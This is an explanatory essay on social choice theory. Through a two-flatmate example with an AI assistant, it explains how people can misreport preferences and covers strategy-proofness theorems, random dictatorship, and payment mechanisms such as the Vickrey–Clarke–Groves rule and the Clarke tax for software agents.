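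Suppose Anna and Carl are choosing a film. Anna's true utilities for a western, a comedy and a documentary are (1, 0.8, 0), and Carl's are (0.5, 1, 0). Under range scaling, honest reports give totals of 1.5, 1.8 and 0, so they watch the comedy. If Anna scores the comedy at 0, the totals are 1.5, 1 and 0, and they watch the western. She gains 0.2 and Carl loses 0.5. Any score below 0.5 for the comedy would have produced the same result.

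This time neither flatmate wants the documentary, so Anna can remove the compromise without risking her worst outcome. Variance scaling doesn't prevent this either. The same lie produces totals of 1.41, 0.52 and −1.93, and the western wins again.

### Why scores move to the ends of the scale

In *range voting*, each voter gives every candidate a score from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. It is range scaling in which the voters do the rescaling themselves. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, favours the method but shows that in a large election the best ballot usually contains only zeros and ones.

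A single ballot matters only when candidates are nearly tied for first place, and in a large electorate a near-tie among three is far less likely than one between two. A voter's score for a candidate therefore matters only if that candidate is close to winning, so the voter should compare that candidate with whoever would win otherwise. If the voter prefers the candidate, every extra fraction of a point helps, so the best score is 1, and by the same reasoning it is 0 if the voter prefers the alternative. A score of 0.7 might describe the voter's feelings accurately, but it gives them less influence on the result.

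Small groups are different because one ballot can easily affect a contest among three options. In one of Smith's examples, you value three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. The other voters' totals are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), and you don't know which. If you vote (1, 0, 0), your favourite wins in the first case and your least favourite wins in the second. If you vote (1, 1, 0), the middle candidate wins in both. The honest ballot (1, 0.5, 0) elects your favourite in the first case and the middle candidate in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the honest ballot gives you an average value of 7.5, and each of the other two gives you 5.

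Honesty isn't always best in small groups, though. Smith also simulated an election with three voters, in which one voter's ballot is known, another's is random, and the third values the middle candidate at 0.832. A nearly honest score of 0.83 for that candidate gives the third voter an expected utility of 0.844. Lowering the score to 0.58, the best Smith found, raises this only slightly, to 0.851, and scoring the candidate at 0 or 1 reduces it to about 0.835. According to *Overstating*, offering more grades makes little difference to which candidates can win when there are few voters.

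### When variance scaling rewards honesty

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 that variance scaling resists lying if all voters share beliefs about which outcomes are likely. Armstrong reports the result but says he doesn't fully understand it. A simplified version shows why it is plausible.

Suppose Anna knows nothing about how the others will vote. As far as she can tell, any two options are equally likely to be nearly tied for first place, and her chance of breaking the tie is proportional to the gap between her scores for them. Let *r*ᵢ be the score she gives option *i* and *u*ᵢ its true utility to her. The pair *i* and *j* then adds (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) to her expected gain, up to a constant factor. Summing over all pairs gives a multiple of

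Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)*r*ᵢ.

Each point she adds to an option's score is therefore worth the difference between that option and her average. What she should do about it depends on the limits the assistant sets:

- If her scores must sum to 1, she should put everything on her favourite.
- If each score can be anything from 0 to 1, she should give 1 to every option above her average and 0 to every option below it. With her original utilities for the living room, that means (1, 1, 0), which overstates her liking for the sitting room.
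- Under mean-to-maximum scaling, she should score her worst option at 0 and all the others equally high.
- Under variance scaling, the spread of her scores is constant, and the sum is largest when the scores are proportional to *u*ᵢ − *ū*. That is an honest report.

The argument still works if some options are more likely to win than others, as long as the assistant gives those options more weight when it measures the spread and uses the same probabilities as the voters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a single set of probabilities for everyone, but reply that adding up the preferences of people with different beliefs causes trouble under any method. That is a fair defence of the scale, but it doesn't restore the incentive to be honest. If Anna thinks an option is twice as likely to be in contention as the assistant assumes, she does best by doubling that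 option's distance from her average in her report.

Smith examines a rule that requires the squares of the scores on each ballot to sum to 1, which is close to variance scaling. If voters in a large election know from polls who the two front-runners are, the best ballot gives those two equal and opposite scores and everyone else zero. Voters end up choosing only between the front-runners, and the winner is usually the same as under ordinary one-vote ballots.

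This may be part of what worried the voting theorist Jameson Quinn. Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment theory, relays Quinn's view that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad. Quinn also objects that a voting method should be judged by how good its outcomes are for the voters, and that resistance to lying is only a means to that. Demski did not follow all of Quinn's reasoning but came to think that range scaling is probably better in practice. When voters are strategic, it turns into approval voting, in which each voter marks every option as acceptable or not, and Demski considers that a fairly good method. One reason to agree, given by Smith, is that under range voting nobody ever has to give their favourite less than the top score, because raising a favourite's score can change the winner only to that favourite.

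Two flatmates are in one respect worse off than a large electorate, because they know each other well. Anna can often guess what Carl will report, and the film example shows that variance scaling offers little protection when she can.

Armstrong states that every normalisation is vulnerable to lying unless it gives one person all the power or sometimes picks an option when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Armstrong gives no proof, but Allan Gibbard proved similar results for much broader classes of rules.

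Anna could also influence the result through the list of options. Armstrong points out that, of the scalings in the table, only range scaling is unaffected by duplicate options. Suppose somebody lists the study twice, once with the desk by the window and once with it by the door, though neither flatmate cares where the desk goes. Under variance scaling, the study was tied with the music room for second place behind the sitting room, but the duplicate puts it ahead of the music room by 0.14. The sitting room still wins, but in a closer contest a duplicate could decide the outcome.

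### Learning to want more

Demski argues that if the assistant could detect every lie, people would have a reason to change what they want. If Anna taught herself to hate comedies, her honest report on the three films would be (1, 0, 0), and she would get her western. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real-life versions of this, and that someone who thinks this way is as close as anyone can come to a utility monster under range scaling. The comparison is speculative, since people become outraged for many other reasons.

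Changing one's preferences is riskier than lying about them. If Anna lies about hating the comedy and the group watches it anyway, she still enjoys it, but if she has learned to hate comedies, she has a miserable evening. People also can't simply choose their feelings, although an owner could change an AI agent's aims quickly.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related problem in 1981 when he argued against the idea that a just society should make everyone equally well off. In his example, Louis deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. Once ordinary things no longer satisfy him, a society that equalises welfare has to take resources from other people to restore him to their level. Dworkin thought that Louis should be free to develop the taste but should pay for it out of an equal share of resources. G. A. Cohen objected that many people have expensive tastes through no fault of their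 own and may deserve help with them.

An assistant that followed Cohen would have to find out why Anna wants what she wants, as well as how much she wants it. This inquiry would be demanding, and it would give her a reason to misreport her history too. Dworkin's approach avoids the inquiry by limiting what each person can claim, but it treats an unlucky person the same as Louis.

### The penalty on altruists

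Strong wants are not the only ones that affect a person's weight. Suppose Anna again gives Carl's utility a weight of λ in her own overall utility, while Carl cares only about himself. If the assistant adds their overall utilities, it maximises

Anna's personal utility + (1 + λ) × Carl's personal utility.

The assistant gives each of them one vote, but part of Anna's goes to Carl. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose the sitting room isn't available. The music room is worth 0.6 to Anna and nothing to Carl. The study is worth 0.6 to Carl and, through him, 0.3 to Anna. The totals are 0.6 for the music room and 0.9 for the study, so Carl gets his study even though Anna prefers the music room. If she hid her concern for him, the two plans would tie, and a coin toss between them would be worth 0.45 to her on average, including her sympathy for Carl, compared with 0.3 for the study. So she has a reason to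 appear more selfish than she is.

Range scaling prevents this when there are only two plans, because it stretches any preference for the music room to the full length of the scale. It doesn't always prevent it when there are more options and more people.

In Demski's example, five siblings all care about each other. Four of them count each sibling's overall utility at 0.1 of their own, while Primus counts each sibling's at 0.2. If the assistant adds up everyone's overall utilities, including all the concern for other people's concerns, the personal wants of each of the other four get about 9 percent more weight than Primus's. A perfectly selfish sibling's wants would get even more weight.

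Demski suggests that a fair system should not punish people for caring about others, and considers counting only personal wants. But that would ignore Anna's real desire for Carl to be happy. One could also argue that Anna isn't being punished. If she cares about Carl, she gets some of what she wants whenever he does well, so it may be right for her personal wants to count for less.

People can reasonably disagree about which of these views is fair, but the incentive is harder to dispute. Counting only personal wants would change the incentive without removing it, because Anna could present her wishes for Carl as personal wants.

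### Counting more than once

All these scalings give each person the same amount of influence, but someone can gain more by counting as several people. Suppose Anna opens a second account with the assistant and both accounts report her honest utilities for the living room. Under range scaling, the totals are 2 for the music room, 2 for the sitting room and 1 for the study. With a third honest account, the music room wins outright. Two identical accounts have the same effect as doubling all of Anna's numbers, which normalisation was supposed to prevent. If she lies and reports (1, 0, 0) from both accounts, the music room wins without a third, with totals of 2, 0.67 and 1.

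False accounts are a problem of incentives, and the assistant can deal with them if it can check who is a real person, but real claimants are harder to deal with. Parfit thought that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living was a much more plausible utility monster than Nozick's, because it requires only more lives, not unimaginably good ones. Ponthiere describes a collective utility monster, a group that receives nearly everything under the sum rule even if no member would do so alone. A large group of very long-lived people could qualify, since a longer life gives each member more opportunity to benefit from resources.

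Software might make such groups easy to create. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Such minds might run faster than human brains or feel more intense pleasure, and their owners could copy them cheaply. Rescaling each mind's report would remove the advantage of feeling more intensely, but larger groups would still count for more.

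Suppose Anna could create a thousand digital minds that all love music rooms. If they have real interests, each one's report is true, and Carl's study would lose. The assistant could make them all share Anna's single vote, which would remove her reason to create them. But if the minds are the equals of Anna and Carl, each would then get about a thousandth of Carl's weight because of a decision Anna made.

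## What the impossibility theorems prove

Each rule so far that uses intensities gives somebody a reason to lie, and theorems from the 1970s show that almost any other such rule would too.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known of these theorems independently, in 1973 and 1975. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and choose one option without using chance. People may hold any ranking at all. As Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, puts it, every such rule has at least one of these features:

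- Somebody can gain by a false report in some situation.
- One person is a *dictator*, meaning that the rule always chooses that person's favourite among the possible outcomes.
- The rule has no more than two possible outcomes, whatever people report.

In a common version, the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first. If there are three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships.

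With only two options, a rule can follow unanimous wishes without creating a dictator or rewarding lies. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* lists all 16 rules by which two people could choose between two options. Only four always choose the option that both people prefer when they agree. Two of the four are dictatorships, and the other two choose a default option unless both people prefer the alternative. Neither default rule rewards lying, because a false report can only help the option that the liar likes less.

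With a third option, people can sometimes gain by ranking their second choice above their favourite. In another of Bonanno's examples, three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. An option wins if at least two voters rank it first, and otherwise *a* wins. Suppose you prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and of the other two voters, one ranks *c* first and the other ranks *a* first. If you rank the options honestly, *a* wins, which is your worst outcome, but you can make *c* win by ranking it first.

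### A proof for two flatmates

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a proof based on one by the economist Arunava Sen. The proof is quite short for Anna, Carl and their three plans. Suppose the assistant's rule uses only rankings, is strategy-proof, and chooses any plan that both flatmates rank first. The ranking ABC means A is best and C is worst.

The proof needs two preliminary facts.

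*Reordering.* Suppose the rule chooses plan X, and Anna then submits a new ranking in which every plan that was below X is still below it. The rule must still choose X. If it switched to a plan she had ranked above X, she could have gained by submitting the new ranking as a lie. If it switched to a plan she had ranked below X, someone whose true ranking was the new one could gain by submitting the old one.

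*Agreement.* If both flatmates rank X above Y, the rule never chooses Y. Suppose it did, and both flatmates then moved X to the top. Every plan that was below Y would still be below Y, so the rule would still have to choose Y. But the rule must choose X when both rank X first, which is a contradiction.

Anna's ranking is ABC and Carl's is CBA. Suppose the rule chooses B, the sitting room.

1. Let Anna report ACB while Carl still reports CBA. Both rank C above B, so the rule can't choose B. It can't choose A either, because Anna would then gain by this lie. So it chooses C.
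2. Let Carl report CAB while Anna reports ABC. By the same reasoning with the flatmates swapped, the rule chooses A.
3. Let Anna report ACB and Carl report CAB. Compared with step 1, Carl has only reordered the plans below C, so the rule must still choose C. Compared with step 2, Anna has only reordered the plans below A, so the rule must still choose A.

The rule can't choose both, so it can't have chosen B. The same argument excludes the plan that is nobody's favourite whenever the flatmates have different favourites, so the rule always chooses somebody's favourite.

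Suppose the rule chooses A when Anna reports ABC and Carl reports CBA. A is Carl's worst plan, so he would gain from any report that changed the outcome. Since the rule is strategy-proof, no such report exists. Anna can therefore get A by ranking it first, whatever Carl reports.

This also protects Anna when A isn't her favourite. Suppose her ranking is BAC and Carl's is CAB. The rule must choose B or C. If it chose C, she would do better by claiming that A was her favourite, so it chooses B. B is Carl's worst plan, and again he can't change the outcome. The same steps show that Anna gets C whenever she ranks it first, so she is a dictator. If the rule had chosen C at the start, Carl would have been the dictator.

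### Adding chance

Making Anna a dictator is unfair to Carl, and a lottery between them seems an easy remedy. Gibbard proved in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule for turning people's rankings into probabilities must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule: *unilateral* rules, which respond to only one person's report, and *duple* rules, which can choose only between two fixed options.

Gibbard gives an example of each kind of lottery and calls them unattractive. In one, the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot wins. In the other, people vote between two randomly drawn options.

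For Anna and Carl, drawing a ballot is the same as tossing a coin between their favourites, which is worth 0.3 to each. Drawing two plans and voting between them is slightly better. Their rankings are exactly opposed, so every vote is a tie, and if a coin breaks the ties, each plan wins a third of the time, which is worth 0.33 to each flatmate. But if the sitting room were the favourite of both, this rule would still leave it out of the vote a third of the time.

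If we don't allow a rule to choose an option when everybody prefers another, only *random dictatorship* remains, in which each person has a fixed probability of making the decision alone. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the earlier result about unilateral and duple rules to procedures where people choose from any finite set of messages, which need not be rankings.

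In an unpublished paper, Aanund Hylland proved the corresponding result for reports of intensity. With at least three options, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that always follows a unanimous first choice, even if everyone can report utilities and the rule can use lotteries. Dutta, Peters and Sen give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2005). They also show that other strategy-proof rules exist if people can't notice very small differences in utility. But if these rules converge as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks, their limit is a random dictatorship.

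Random dictatorship can be very wasteful. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a thousand people each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice, which the rule never picks. If each person values their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship gives each person an expected value of 0.001, whereas the second choice would give everyone 0.9.

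The flatmates lose less, but for the same reason. Random dictatorship gives them 0.3 each, whereas the sum rule would give them 0.4 each if they were honest. Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't restore the compromise that lying prevented.

Gibbard also proved that a strategy-proof rule must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer another. Both flatmates would prefer the sitting room to the coin toss. A rule that is strategy-proof for all possible preferences must therefore either leave them with an inferior lottery in cases like this or give one of them all the power.

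### Why more detailed reports do not help

Anna's ranking doesn't tell the assistant how much she would mind the sitting room, but asking her to score the plans wouldn't help if the assistant's rule doesn't use chance. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose Carl's report is fixed, and the assistant chooses A for some of Anna's possible scores and B for others, though all of them rank A above B. Anna will always submit scores that lead to A. To be strategy-proof, the assistant has to choose the same plan for every set of scores with the same ranking, so it can use only the rankings.

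Kenneth Arrow argued that there is no reliable way to find out how intense people's preferences are. Dasgupta and Maskin support this view in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* by proving that voting rules that use intensities can't be strategy-proof.

Richer kinds of report don't help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the original theorem for any *game form*, a procedure in which each person chooses an action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. The actions could be scores, essays, long conversations with an AI, or everyday behaviour that the AI observes. Only a trivial procedure can guarantee that everyone always has a *dominant strategy*, an action that is best for them whatever the others do.

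A strategy-proof rule that uses lotteries can learn something about intensity. Ehlers and colleagues give an example that amounts to offering a person with the ranking ABC a choice between two lotteries:

- A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/2
- B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4

With her original utilities, Anna values the lotteries at 0.25 and 0.3, so she picks the one that favours B. Her choice shows that she prefers B to C more strongly than she prefers A to B. She has no reason to lie, because she gets the lottery she picks. But neither lottery guarantees her A, even if Carl wants A too, so the assistant learns how strong her preferences are by exposing her to a real risk of an outcome she doesn't want.

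A strategy-proof assistant can learn only a limited amount from the scores people report. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if small changes in those scores never cause large jumps in the probabilities of outcomes, a strategy-proof rule can use only rankings. Even without that condition, the rule must ignore the unit and the zero of each person's utilities in all but a negligible set of cases. Anna therefore can't get a larger share by claiming to feel everything nine times as strongly as Carl, even if she does. Without other evidence, the assistant can't tell a real utility monster from someone pretending to be one.

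### Correcting for exaggeration

Gibbard's 1973 theorem still applies if an experienced assistant expects Anna to exaggerate and tries to correct for it, for example by treating a report of (1, 0, 0) as (0.6, 0.4, 0). This is because the correction is part of the procedure that turns Anna's messages into an outcome.

Suppose Carl reports (0, 0, 1) and the assistant interprets this as (0, 0.4, 0.6). If some report by Anna would now lead to the music room, she can send that report whether or not she would mind the sitting room. If no report would lead there, the assistant chooses something else even when the sitting room is nearly worthless to her and she badly wants the music room. A better estimate of how much people usually exaggerate doesn't remove this problem, because Anna can respond to whatever correction the assistant makes.

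Economists describe this in general terms with the *revelation principle*. Suppose that under some complicated procedure each person has a best strategy that depends only on their own preferences. An assistant could ask people for their true preferences, work out each person's best strategy and carry it out for them. The outcome would be the same, and nobody would gain by lying to the assistant, since a lie could only make it use the wrong strategy. Any outcome that people can reach by exaggerating skilfully under such a procedure can therefore also be reached under a rule that makes honesty best, so the limits on honest rules apply to these procedures too.

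Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, once suggested building the manipulation into the rule in this way, in a discussion of AIs that could change their own utility functions to get a better bargain. Dai proposed computing how each participant would want to change its utility function under the original rule, then applying that rule to the changed functions. The participants would then have no further reason to change them. Dai accepted that the new rule might lose some attractive properties of the old one, but argued that the old rule had never really had them, because the participants would have manipulated it.

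When there are only two people and each person's numbers must sum to 1, each does best by giving their favourite option the full 1. An assistant that did this for Anna and Carl would turn their honest reports into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then toss a coin, so the sum rule would become random dictatorship. The assistant would know that both flatmates value the sitting room at 0.4, but it could keep them honest only by never acting on that information.

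The new rule does protect the flatmate who is less willing or less able to lie, because the assistant exaggerates equally well for both. Under the original rule, an honest Anna gets nothing if Carl exaggerates.

Dai's method is harder to apply when the best lie depends on what other people do. The assistant then has to find a set of lies that are all best responses to one another. If people can report numbers of any size, no such set exists. When such a set does exist, honesty is best for each person only if the others are honest too.

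### How much the theorems leave open

A rule isn't strategy-proof if one person could gain by lying in one conceivable situation. Bonanno gives an example with three voters in which one voter's first choice counts for 1.5 points and the others' count for 1 each. The favoured voter can never gain by lying, but the rule is still manipulable because the others sometimes can. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise or how much the liar gains. In Smith's simulated three-voter election, the gain was less than 1 percent.

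The theorem applies equally to small and large groups, but in a large group a single report seldom changes anything. If a hundred other people are each equally likely to support either of two leading options, the chance that they split evenly is about 8%. With ten thousand other people it is about 0.8%, and it is far smaller if one option is clearly ahead.

Lies aren't always harmful either. In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) describes Aki Lehtinen's argument that strategic voting can let people express how strongly they feel under rules that ask only for rankings. Someone who greatly fears one option may abandon their favourite to stop it, while someone who hardly minds it votes honestly. So the harm has to be shown separately, as with the flatmates' loss of their compromise. Laiho also finds no agreement on which voting rules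 are most open to manipulation, because the measures depend on different assumptions.

### Knowing something about people's preferences

The theorem also assumes that people could rank the options in any order, which is sometimes unrealistic. With the thermostat, each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their target. Preferences like this, over any options that lie along a line, are called *single-peaked*. With such preferences, the median is strategy-proof and makes nobody a dictator. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, presents single-peaked preferences as one of the main ways around the theorem and describes a generalised version of the median.

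The flatmates' plans can also lie on a line, with the sitting room between the music room and the study. Their preferences are then single-peaked as long as neither flatmate ranks the sitting room last. The proof above doesn't work for single-peaked preferences, because it uses the rankings ACB and CAB, which both put B last.

With two people, the assistant can add a fixed vote for B and take the median of the three votes. Anna votes for A and Carl votes for C, so the median is B and each gets 0.4. Neither can gain by lying. But if Anna's true ranking were ACB, she could vote for C and get an outcome she prefers to B. The rule is strategy-proof only if the assumption about preferences is true.

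The median also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the flatmates' utilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), it would still choose the sitting room and give them 0.1 each. Ehlers and colleagues point out that under single-peaked preferences a strategy-proof rule can use only people's favourite options.

The assistant can do better if it already knows that Anna's favourite is A and Carl's is C. It could ask each of them privately whether they would prefer the sitting room to a coin toss between the other two plans. If both say yes, it chooses the sitting room, and otherwise it tosses the coin. Anna's answer matters only if Carl says yes, and it then decides between the two options she was asked to compare, so she has no reason to lie.

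| Rule | Each gets if B is worth 0.4 and a favourite 0.6 | Each gets if B is worth 0.1 and a favourite 0.9 | What the assistant relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 0.4 | 0.45 | Honest reports |
| Random dictatorship | 0.3 | 0.45 | Nothing |
| Median with a fixed vote for B | 0.4 | 0.1 | Neither flatmate ranks B last |
| B if both prefer it to a coin toss | 0.4 | 0.45 | The favourites are A and C |

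In these two cases, asking for consent to the compromise does as well as the sum rule would with honest flatmates. This doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, because the consent rule would not follow a unanimous first choice if both flatmates wanted the music room. The consent rule can also miss a good compromise. On a scale from 0 for each flatmate's worst plan to 1 for their best, Anna might value the sitting room at 0.4 and Carl at 0.9. The sitting room would then have the highest total, but Anna would refuse it.

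### A weaker standard of honesty

Economists often accept a weaker condition than strategy-proofness. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty be a person's best strategy on average, given what they believe about the others' preferences and assuming the others are honest.

*Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) applies this standard to a problem with the same structure as the flatmates'. Two people rank three restaurants in opposite orders, and both rankings are common knowledge. Only the value each person places on the compromise is private. If these values are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the compromise is again the efficient choice when they add up to more than 1.

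They prove that no rule can always make the efficient choice and also satisfy the weaker standard. To see how honesty breaks down, suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the assistant tosses a coin whenever it rejects the compromise. If Anna's true value is *t* and she reports *r*, an honest Carl's value is high enough for the compromise with probability *r*. Her expected utility is

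*rt* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2 + *r*(*t* − 1/2).

She should report 1 if *t* is above one half and 0 if it is below. Anna's true value is 2/3, so she overstates her liking for the compromise, whereas she understated it when each person's numbers had to sum to 1.

The news for designers is better than the proof suggests. Börgers and Postl find that the best rule satisfying the weaker standard loses surprisingly little. In their model, the chance of getting one's favourite works somewhat like money, because people pay for a better chance of the compromise by giving up some of it. (Actual payments make further rules possible.)

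When all values are equally likely, even the simple consent rule achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over a coin toss between the favourites. The coin toss gives the two people a total value of 1, the consent rule averages 1.125, and a perfectly efficient choice would average about 1.17.

These results depend on knowing the rankings in advance. Ehlers and colleagues prove that when people may have any ranking, the sum rule fails the weaker standard too, under fairly mild assumptions about what people believe. Changing the weights doesn't help unless one person gets all the weight.

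### Lies that are hard to compute

Another possible defence, proposed by John Bartholdi and colleagues in the late 1980s, is to choose a voting rule under which a profitable lie exists but is hard to find. Some rules make the search *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates and voters grows. Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah list the single transferable vote among these rules. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. The search is easy for other rules, including plurality and the points system that gives more points to higher-ranked candidates.

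NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, and Shah notes in the slides that ordinary cases may be easy. Many rules have fast methods for finding a useful lie when the number of options is fixed, and some methods succeed in almost all cases. NP-hardness doesn't protect a household choosing among three plans, because there are only six possible rankings and Anna can check each of them against what she expects Carl to report.

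Manipulation may have been rare in larger decisions mainly because people don't bother to calculate. Twenty options can be ranked in more than two quintillion ways, and few voters would try to work out which ranking serves them best. A capable AI agent could easily run that search for its owner. It could also estimate what other people will report, which is often the harder part for a person. The worst cases would probably remain hard for the agent too, but a designer has no reason to expect real decisions to be worst cases.

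## Payments, votes and point budgets that make exaggeration costly

An assistant can make exaggeration unprofitable, no matter how well someone calculates it, by charging people for their influence on the choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because the assistant can assume that everyone would rather pay less, which rules out many of the rankings the theorem allows.

### Charging people for the losses they cause

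The best-known scheme is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, named after three economists who published versions of it between 1961 and 1973. The assistant applies the sum rule to the reports, then charges each person the loss their report causes everybody else. In an auction, for example, the highest bidder pays what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have got it (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987, *Incentive-based Decentralization*).

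Suppose one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each flatmate. If Anna had no preference, the assistant would choose Carl's study (C), which is worth 0.6 to him. Her honest report changes the choice to the sitting room (B), which is worth 0.4 to him, so she pays the difference, 0.2. The table compares this with two other reports Anna could make, assuming Carl is honest.

| Anna's report | Plan chosen | Worth to Anna | Her payment | Net |
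|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ten times her true numbers | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No preference | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Anna forces the music room (A), she pays as much as she gains from it. Carl is in the same position, so he also reports honestly, pays 0.2 and nets 0.2.

Anna can never do better than to report honestly. She pays Carl's highest score minus his score for the chosen plan, and she can't affect his highest score. After the payment, she is left with her true utility for the chosen plan plus Carl's score for it, minus a constant. If she reports honestly, the assistant chooses the plan that maximises this sum, so no other report can leave her better off. This is true whatever Carl reports, so the rule is strategy-proof. The scores don't need to be capped or normalised.

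Other versions of the rule add an amount to each person's payment that depends only on what the others report. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any rule that always makes the efficient choice and gives everyone a dominant strategy belongs to this family.

### Where the money goes

The flatmates get their compromise, but together they pay 0.4 for it. If the assistant throws the money away, their total falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 they get when there are no payments and both exaggerate. Payments therefore do more harm than the exaggeration they prevent, unless somebody can use the money.

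The assistant could give Anna's payment to Carl and Carl's to Anna, but that would give each of them a reason to exaggerate. Carl pays for the loss he causes Anna, and the size of that loss is calculated from her report. If she scores the sitting room at 0.21 instead of 0.4, it still wins with a total of 0.61, but Carl now has to pay her 0.39. She nets 0.59, compared with 0.4 for an honest report. If Carl also reports 0.21, the sitting room's total drops to 0.42 and the assistant tosses a coin between the other two plans. The winner pays the other 0.6, so each flatmate averages 0.3, the same as when both exaggerated without any payments.

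Cleverer refunds don't solve the problem in general. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, cite several proofs from the mid-1970s that no rule of this kind can always balance its budget. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that there are exceptions when everyone's utility function has a particular quadratic form. They also cite a result that the expected imbalance can become negligible in a large group choosing between two options. A single report rarely changes a large group's choice, and people who don't change the choice pay nothing, so a group as small as two flatmates is close to the worst case.

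### Payments based on what others probably want

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet made the payments sum to zero by settling for Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty only has to be best on average. Kenneth Arrow developed a similar method at about the same time. Under the *expected-externality rule*, each person receives a payment equal to the benefit their report is expected to bring the others, and the others fund it. The assistant calculates this benefit from shared beliefs about what the others want, not from their reports.

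In the earlier flatmates example, each flatmate scores the sitting room from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. The assistant chooses the sitting room if the two scores add up to more than 1, and otherwise tosses a coin between the other plans. Without payments, if Anna's true score is *t* and she reports *r*, her expected value is 1/2 + *r*(*t* − 1/2), so she exaggerates.

Her report affects Carl too. If he is honest, his expected utility is

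1/2 + *r*(1 − *r*)/2.

A report of 0 gives Carl only the coin toss. A report of 1 forces the sitting room on him even when he hates it, which is no better for him on average. He does best when she reports 1/2. The assistant therefore makes Carl pay Anna *r*(1 − *r*)/2, which brings her expected utility to

1/2 + *rt* − *r*²/2.

This is highest when *r* = *t*, so she should be honest. She also has to pay Carl for his report, but she can't influence that amount. With the flatmates' true scores of 2/3, each owes the other 1/9 and the debts cancel. They get the sitting room, and each keeps the full 0.4 it is worth on the original scale.

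The rule depends heavily on the shared beliefs. The version above assumes that Anna's wants tell her nothing about Carl's, and that everyone knows what everyone else believes. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this very restrictive, though they prove that a weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many possible preferences. The flatmates probably don't meet the original condition, because they know each other. Suppose Anna's true score is 0.4 and she knows that Carl's is 2/3. An honest report leads to the sitting room and gives her 0.4 plus a payment of 0.12. If she reports slightly less than 1/3, the group loses a good compromise, but she gets the coin toss, worth 0.5 to her, plus a payment of 0.11.

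Pratt and Zeckhauser describe another case in which the method fails. A polluter might be the only one who knows how badly today's emissions will harm people downstream. Payments can depend only on what the polluter reports and does, so a polluter with given costs would behave the same way whether the harm was large or small.

Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. At a Stanford seminar, Zeckhauser used the method to offer Arrow a necktie, and the audience helped estimate how much Arrow might be willing to pay. A household assistant would need estimates that neither flatmate could bias in their own favour.

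### An early proposal for software agents

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed such payments for AI. Their software agents would settle disagreements by voting under Clarke's version of the rule, known as the *Clarke tax*, instead of negotiating. In one of their examples, five agents score three possible states of the world. Without one agent's vote, a different state would have won by 12 points, so that agent pays a tax of 12.

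They also worked through a problem in which three agents want to stack coloured blocks in different ways. If each agent gives full marks to any arrangement that meets its goal and zero to everything else, the agent with the most valuable goal wins the vote and pays a tax of 3. If each agent instead scores arrangements by how many moves they are from its goal, an arrangement one move away from all three goals wins, and nobody pays tax. So even honest agents can miss a compromise if they measure their preferences too crudely.

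To address the budget problem, Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed giving the tax to agents outside the voting group. Anna and Carl, for example, could pay their neighbours. If the neighbours had the same disagreement and paid Anna and Carl in return, both households would get their money back, and nobody could increase what they received by lying about their preferences for their own living room. Somebody would have to keep accounts and enforce debts, although Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest that agents could settle up later by working for one another, without a common currency.

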